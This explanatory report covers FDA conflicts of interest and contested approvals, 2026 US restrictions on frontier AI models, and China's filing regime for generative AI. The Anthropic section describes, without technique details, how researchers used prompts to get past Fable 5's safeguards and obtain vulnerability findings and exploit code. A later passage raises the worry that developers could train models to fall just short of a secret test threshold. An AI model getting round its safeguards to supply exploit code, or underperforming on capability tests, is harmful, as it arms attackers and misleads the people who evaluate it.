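Bien and Prasad (BMJ, 2016) followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of the 26 who had left the agency later worked or consulted for the drug industry. A 2018 investigation by the journal Science looked at reviewers who had worked on 28 approved drugs. Eleven of the 16 who had left for new jobs worked or consulted for companies they had recently regulated.

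These figures show that reviewers had an opportunity to favor their future employers, but neither investigation tested whether they did. Science started from approved drugs, so it could not show whether companies also hired reviewers who had refused their applications. An expert in cancer trials has few possible employers outside universities and drug companies, and a company might prefer a strict reviewer who can predict the FDA's objections.

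Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) ran a better test on American patent examiners, who each decide many applications from many firms. They found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that this leniency was associated with weaker patents. Drug reviewers might behave the same way, but the method would be hard to apply to them because the FDA decides far fewer applications and teams share the work.

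### Payments to committee members

Members of the FDA's advisory committees are mostly academics and doctors. The agency checks their financial interests before a meeting, but companies can pay them afterwards. In another 2018 investigation, Science searched public records of payments to 107 doctors who had sat on committees that reviewed 28 drugs. It found that 40 had later received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competing firms. Of those 40, 26 had received more than $100,000.

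A payment after a vote could be a reward, but companies also pay leading specialists for their expertise, and the FDA picks committee members for the same reason. Science did not compare the votes of paid and unpaid members, so it too found an opportunity for influence but did not show that payments affected decisions.

Pham-Kanter (2014) made such a comparison, using interests that members declared before voting at meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. This is better evidence that money affects votes, although a doctor who already believed in a company's drug might be more willing to work for it.

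Biased votes may not change a committee's advice. In an earlier study of 221 meetings, Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that the majority would have stayed on the same side at every meeting without the votes of members who had declared conflicts. Since the FDA can also ignore the advice, a few paid members are unlikely to decide whether a drug reaches the market, except perhaps in a close case. The FDA could still disclose more about these members. In March 2026, GAO called on it to finalise its guidance on committee conflicts, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

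### Eteplirsen

In 2016 the FDA approved Sarepta's drug eteplirsen for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys muscle, usually puts boys in a wheelchair by their early teens and kills many in their twenties or thirties. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and the drug is meant to help their bodies make a shortened form of it.

Sarepta's main study compared only 12 boys with patients from older records. In April 2016 families filled the advisory committee's meeting and described boys who could still walk or feed themselves. The committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the study did not show that the drug worked. The FDA then asked for more muscle samples, which showed that average dystrophin in 12 boys had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

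The review team thought this was too small to matter. Ellis Unger, the senior official who supervised the team, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's main drug centre, overruled him and granted accelerated approval because she judged that the extra dystrophin was reasonably likely to help. Unger appealed within the agency, but Robert Califf, then the commissioner, deferred to Woodcock. Sarepta had to confirm the benefit in another trial by 2021, but that trial ran years late.

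The public knows about this dispute because the FDA published the appeal with its review file. The file also records that Woodcock told colleagues that Sarepta needed to be "capitalized", meaning that it needed money from investors to continue its research. Critics took this as proof that she had put the company first, but a regulator who believed that Sarepta's method could help other boys with the disease might worry about the company's survival for their sake. The file shows that she overruled her staff and was aware of the company's finances, but it does not establish that Sarepta had persuaded her to misjudge the evidence.

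### Aducanumab

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, in two nearly identical trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease. It stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, Biogen found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

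In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. An FDA statistician had also argued against the company's case. The following June the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. It had not asked the committee to vote on that justification. Three members resigned in protest.

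Two House committees investigated for 18 months and reported in December 2022 that the approval was "rife with irregularities". They found that FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. The FDA and Biogen also jointly wrote a briefing paper for the advisory committee's experts. The FDA considered an ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval within about three weeks. It approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage of the disease.

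The FDA replied that it based the decision on the science, and its own review found the contacts appropriate. Agencies often work closely with companies on difficult drugs, and the FDA encourages early meetings to avoid wasted trials. The joint paper is harder to defend, because the committee's value came from its independence.

The aducanumab findings come closer than any other evidence in this area to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Biogen pressed for approval, officials worked unusually closely with the company, and the agency moved towards Biogen's position against outside advice. But the investigators did not show that officials would have refused the drug without those contacts. Some of the damage was also contained later, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited payment to patients in trials and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

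### Patients' demands and honest uncertainty

People with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a drug that probably won't work. Suppose denying patients an effective drug would do four times as much harm as giving them a useless one. By the formula for approval thresholds, the FDA should approve the drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. Woodcock and Unger could have agreed on Sarepta's data and still reached opposite conclusions by weighing those harms differently.

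The science was also uncertain. When the FDA approved aducanumab, nobody knew whether removing amyloid would slow Alzheimer's. A larger trial of lecanemab, a similar antibody, later found that patients taking it declined 27% less than those on a placebo. This partly supports the FDA's reasoning about amyloid, but it does not show that aducanumab itself worked.

Carpenter's model also predicts that organised patients will get faster decisions even from an agency that no company has captured. But patient groups are not always independent of industry. McCoy and colleagues (2017) found that at least 83% of 104 large American groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The families at the eteplirsen meeting wanted the drug without any company's prompting, but industry funding can determine which groups have the staff and publicity to be heard.

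The law limits how far these explanations can justify an approval. Congress has told the FDA to require substantial evidence, so officials may not approve a drug just because desperate patients are willing to try it. High prices also increase the harm done by a useless drug, because insurers and taxpayers must pay for it. Eteplirsen cost about $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and aducanumab initially cost $56,000.

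The two cases are not typical either. In a January 2025 report, the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including eteplirsen and aducanumab. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with about 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and took the stricter position in three-quarters of those disagreements. If the FDA usually favored industry, it would probably have taken the more lenient position in most of them.

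### Priority vouchers

The fast-review vouchers the FDA introduced in June 2025 gave politicians a more direct way to influence drug review. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included affordability and moving production to the United States. The criteria were broad enough to cover many drugs, and the government could reward a company for concessions unrelated to its drug's safety or effectiveness.

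On 6 November 2025, the White House announced deals with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk to lower the prices of their weight-loss drugs. The FDA announced vouchers for both companies' drugs the same day. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, notes wider concern that companies which met Donald Trump's demands were receiving preferential treatment. The link between price deals and vouchers gave companies a reason to please the president if they wanted a faster decision from a scientific agency, even though supporters could reply that affordability was a published criterion and that patients benefit from lower prices.

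The FDA awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. For a popular drug, eight months of extra sales can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, and the FDA refused to approve bitopertin even though it had a voucher. The evidence therefore points to political influence over which drugs were reviewed first rather than which were approved. To test properly for favouritism, researchers would need to know which companies asked for a voucher and did not get one.

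Speed could also have affected the quality of the reviews. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Stein had supported aducanumab's approval, so he is not reflexively cautious. It will take years of safety data to find out whether he is right about the vouchers.

McGovern, citing Reuters, reports that the agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Career scientists have resumed control of review times for the nine drugs still in the programme. The health department denies shelving the programme and says it is refining it after a public hearing.

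### Changes at the top

Five people led the FDA's main drug centre during 2025. Richard Pazdur, who had run the agency's cancer work for years, took the job in November and retired within weeks. Peter Marks, the head of the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, had been forced out in March after clashing with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over vaccines.

His successor was Vinay Prasad, who had co-written the study of reviewers' later jobs. In July 2025, after patients treated with Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne died, the FDA asked the company to stop shipping it. Patients' families and conservative activists attacked Prasad. The FDA then let Sarepta resume shipments for boys who could still walk, saying the most recent death was unrelated to the treatment. Prasad left the agency a day later and returned in under two weeks. The timing suggests political pressure on him personally,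 but the FDA had a medical reason for letting shipments resume.

New leaders can also change policy for every company at once. Under Makary, the FDA reduced the number of main trials it normally expects from two to one, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. The law already allowed this, and an elected government may appoint people who will use that freedom. Such a change is less worrying than a favour to one company, because it applies to the government's friends and opponents alike and outsiders can debate it openly.

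The FDA still had no permanent replacement for Makary in December 2026. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after she lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, flavoured vapes and access to abortion drugs (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Analysts did not expect the withdrawal to disrupt the agency. Most applications never reach the commissioner, and the career staff who decide them do not need Senate confirmation.

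## Has the United States begun to license frontier AI models?

In June 2026, the US government required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. The government dropped the requirement after 18 days. AI companies can now let officials test their most advanced models before release, under an officially voluntary framework that the White House had not published by mid-October. No statute requires developers to get approval, but developers have seen that the government can stop a release.

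### Executive Order 14409

The Commerce Department was already testing AI models with their makers' consent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small team within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The earlier agreements did not require the centre to publish its findings.

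In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration began planning a wider testing programme, but infighting over how strict and how mandatory it should be delayed the executive order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

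*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

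The 30 days of government access end when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe this as a review in the 30 days before public release. If those partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public could wait more than six weeks after the government first got access.

One section of Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials cannot cite that section as authority for a licence, but it does not stop them from using powers they already have, which another section expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

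The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing" and identifies weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

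Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening.

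The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could use the same method to reach the underlying model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the administration also maintains Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

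In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It argued that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because no developer can make a model impossible to trick. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

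Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the government restricted Fable for something people could already do with unrestricted models. However, a bypass also indicates how well the safeguards work in general, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials could reasonably have wanted to know more before leaving the model on the market, though that would justify a short pause more easily than an indefinite ban.

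On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

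By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, dedicated staff and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of this continued existing work, but the promises went well beyond fixing the flaw that Amazon had found, and Anthropic made them while officials were deciding whether it could sell its best product.

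### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick sent his second letter. The company had planned an open launch, but two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, wanted it to start with a small group of approved partners. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

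About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The model was fit for release under OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. It accepted the limits on access as the quickest route to a general release. However, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

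On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it the next day. The company had received no is-informed letter, so it could legally have refused to wait, but it had just seen its closest competitor lose two models overnight.

### Did the government have the legal authority?

At first, outsiders could not tell which law the government had used. Just Security guessed in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the Commerce Department had relied on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Mayer Brown later identified two different grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a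 licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds depend on the idea that giving someone access to a model is an export. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on similar services, BIS concluded that a customer who uses software on a company's computers, without receiving the source code or underlying technology, does not receive an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

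It is also unclear whether export law covers AI models. Earlier controls applied to source code or model weights, but the letter applied to the model itself. The law defines technology partly as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

The military-intelligence ground is also a problem because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. The government could argue that a narrower rule would have been useless because a Chinese spy can easily pretend to be Canadian, but this practical argument does not show that the regulation allows a wider ban.

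A court may never rule on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the government's powers, which is one of the few challenges export law permits. But a judge could find the case moot because the government has withdrawn the controls. Anthropic could comply with the letter without accepting the government's legal theory, and it had commercial reasons to settle, since it relied on federal contracts and had recently filed to go public.

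### Who assessed the risk?

In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he contrasted such letters with licence applications, which other departments normally review.

He was probably right about the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS alone decide to notify a company. His argument was weaker for emerging technologies, because the same section of the act requires the president to set up an interagency process to identify them before Commerce controls them. In either case, the departments that would have reviewed a licence for one foreign customer had no formal say in a decision that affected all of Anthropic's customers.

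Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and added that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Both accounts could be true. A call from Amazon might have alerted officials, who then did their own assessment. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models, but it also develops models of its own, so its motives are hard to guess. Whether the government checked the claim matters more than Amazon's motives, and on that question Kessler referred the committee to the testing centre at NIST. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed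 that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre already thought so on 12 June, Lutnick either had other evidence or gave its opinion little weight. Anthropic does not give the date of the tests, and the centre has not published its own account.

The public is now less likely to see such accounts. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its stated job is to be the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing.

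In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

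Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the people who test a model answer to the people who decide what to do about it. One argument for this arrangement is that many agencies share the work and somebody needs to coordinate it; a White House official cited coordination problems. The centre was also never fully independent, because it belonged to a department run by a political appointee. But if the White House overruled the testers or pressed them to change a finding, outsiders would probably not find out. At the FDA, the published review file for eteplirsen revealed such a dispute.

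### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The next day it showed the document to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and it did not plan to show it to anyone else.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people at or near that meeting. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers only models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and the developer would log everyone who did. Officials from across the administration would take part, with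 no single office in charge.

The framework leaves out open models, which is surprising on security grounds because nobody can withdraw them after release. Officials get an early look only at closed models, which are the easiest to switch off later. The administration may have thought that it could do little about Chinese open models anyway, or it may have listened to Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, which have opposed early restrictions on open models.

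Secrecy about the test threshold is easier to defend than secrecy about the framework. If developers knew exactly which hacking tasks made a model "covered", some might train their models to fall just short. The order classifies the threshold for all models, but not the framework, which deals largely with procedures such as confidentiality and early access. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

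Critics from different political camps objected. Chris McGuire, the former official who also criticised the Nvidia licences, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced it (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

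The senators had some grounds for asking, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft before the deadline. An agency with little experience of frontier models needs advice from the companies that build them, and the order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". But the FDA publishes its agreements with industry on fees and review times, so other companies and patients can see what it has promised. In this case, nobody outside the August meeting can compare the draft with the final text to see what the three companies gained.

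Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy itself favours the largest companies, because they can plan a release around rules their competitors have never read. The disadvantage is small for a start-up whose models are far from the frontier, since the framework would probably not cover them. It is larger for a company about to build its first model that might be covered, because it would want to know how long to allow for a review and what security its computers need.

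### Trusted partners

Early access to a powerful model is valuable because a bank with a two-week lead over its competitors can find and fix its own security flaws first, and a security company can sell that service to others. The order lets developers and the government choose together who gets early access, but it sets no criteria beyond the broad aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

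The lists for Mythos and GPT-5.6 seem to have come about in different ways. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his second letter to Anthropic, which described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios reported that the government had approved each one. Sharing names gives officials a chance to object but, unlike approval, doesn't require their consent. The difference may have been slight in practice, as OpenAI was unlikely to give the model to a company that officials had objected to.

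The government has not explained why an organisation did or did not make either list, and there is no known way to appeal. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but little would prevent it, since neither the criteria nor the list would have to be public.

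### What four cases can show

The record covers only a few models from three companies.

| Model | What the government did | Who could use it in the meantime | Length of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign access | No customers | 18 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Required a licence, then exempted a list of organisations | No customers for two weeks, then over 100 organisations | 18 days |
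| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | About 20 companies at first | 13 days |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Got access before release | No reported limit | None reported |

All four models eventually reached their intended users, but a 100% approval rate means very little with so few cases. There is also no public count of the reviews since August, and a developer that expected trouble could have delayed a model or weakened it before showing it to anyone.

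The two cases allow a rough check on whether the government treated the companies consistently. Officials gave the same reason for restricting Fable and GPT-5.6, and kept each from the general public for two to three weeks. But Anthropic received a legal order three days after launching Fable, while OpenAI received a request before launching GPT-5.6. The administration says it treated them differently because OpenAI had worked closely with it from the start and Anthropic had ignored a warning. Anthropic responds that it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government.

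Some observers suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. An export control with no published evidence would have been a convenient way to punish it. However, the government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, despite its very different relations with the two companies, and lifted Anthropic's controls fairly quickly. This is evidence against simple retaliation, but officials may still have been more willing to use coercion against a company they already disliked. Even Conner, a severe critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

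### Is "de facto licensing" the right name?

From 12 to 30 June, the United States licensed two frontier models in the ordinary legal sense. Foreign access was illegal unless the Commerce Department permitted it, and the department decided case by case who was exempt. The ban did not formally apply to Americans, but it had the same effect on them because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

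The system in place since then is harder to classify. Critics on the left and the right both call it de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, used almost the same phrase in June as Conner did later, and complained that not even the administration seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, thinks companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

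One person interviewed for Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", and another source said it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". The administration has also kept using voluntary promises. On 30 September, six companies signed a commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

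A drug company that sells an unapproved drug commits an offence, but a developer that releases a model without consulting anyone does not. To stop the release, the government would have to send another letter and might have to defend a doubtful legal theory in court. The framework also does not restrict open models or require permission to train any model, so it is much narrower than the licensing that Altman and others proposed in 2023.

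In practice, though, the threat of a letter may be enough to make developers come forward. When asked what would make the next one do so, Kessler said companies had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the order. A sudden shutdown can do a company more harm than a 30-day review, even though the review lasts longer than the 18 days for which Anthropic lost Fable. A company can use the review period for its own final tests, whereas a shutdown cuts off paying customers, and nobody knew on 12 June how long Fable's would last. A company preparing to sell shares would also find it hard to explain to investors that its main product might become unavailable overnight.

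Anthropic's behaviour after the controls ended also supports the critics. On 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence to give anyone access to Mythos, it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have the model. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models that summer. Whether the term still applies depends on whether a developer could now release a model despite an official objection, and none is known to have tried.

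## How does China approve generative AI services?

In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Under the law, this is a filing rather than a licence, but officials test the service first and can withhold the filing until they are satisfied. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process. The CAC does not reveal how many companies tried and gave up, so the approval rate is unknown.

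### Which services must file

Seven departments of China's central government issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

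Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials interpret this phrase broadly and apply it to practically every public chatbot and image generator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the requirements may also cover some products meant only for businesses.

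China introduced the algorithm filing in 2022 for recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos users see. A provider had ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment, so the filing was a registration rather than a licence. In 2023 the government extended it to "deep synthesis", which largely overlaps with generative AI. According to a law firm's guide, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. Baidu therefore made two filings for its Ernie model, one for its consumer app and one for products it sells to businesses.

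The CAC then added a separate filing for generative AI, which the Measures do not describe. Lawyers call this and the earlier algorithm filing "dual filing". The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

For the generative AI filing, a company submits its own security assessment, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and other documents. It also gives officials test accounts so they can question the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

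### Why lawyers call it an approval

The Measures distinguish filings from permits, since Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any permit required by other laws. Scholars have disagreed about whether the generative AI filing is more like a simple filing or a permit. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots.

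The CAC may take down a service that skips the filing, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Yin and colleagues. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm 植德律师事务所. Many of those products probably broke rules other than the filing requirement.

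The process works as discretionary licensing, because a public service needs a filing and officials decide when a model is good enough to get one. The CAC's notices refer only to completed filings, but the Chinese press sometimes describes the process as approval, as in China Daily's headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

### The tests

To prepare for the filing, companies use a national standard, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and is formally only recommended, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for registering large models.

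The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, and include terrorism, pornography and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and badly wrong answers in fields such as medicine. Each company writes its own banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly.

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Required result |
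|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000, for people and software alike | At least 90% free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
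| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test, which uses questions the model should answer, stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything political. For a general-purpose model, these questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to give acceptable answers on some sensitive topics.

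The thresholds are looser than they seem. Up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 can contain one of the listed risks, and the standard combines all the risks into a single pass rate. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 on any one political risk, so a model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. Officials who ran their own tests would probably notice that failure, but they do not publish what they test. All the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected content to matter most.

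Someone also has to judge whether an answer harms "the national image", and each company writes its own criteria for recognising risks, so two companies could both report 92% while applying different criteria. The FCC's formula for scoring broadcasters had the same weakness, because it applied exact arithmetic to subjective judgements.

Companies that must pass the tests in the 2025 standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped to draft it, alongside universities and state bodies. This gave them a chance to make the tests easier for themselves, though it does not show that they did. A start-up can still read the standard and prepare for it, which it cannot do with the White House's unpublished framework. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release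 new models.

The tests have little to do with the catastrophic risks that led Altman and others to propose licensing. An earlier version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make malware or biological weapons. It set no threshold for these abilities, and none of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard mentions them by name. A company could meet the tests' thresholds without measuring how much its model would help someone create a dangerous virus.

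### How many services have passed

The CAC now publishes new totals about every two months, most recently in its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Bit Wise, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

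| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

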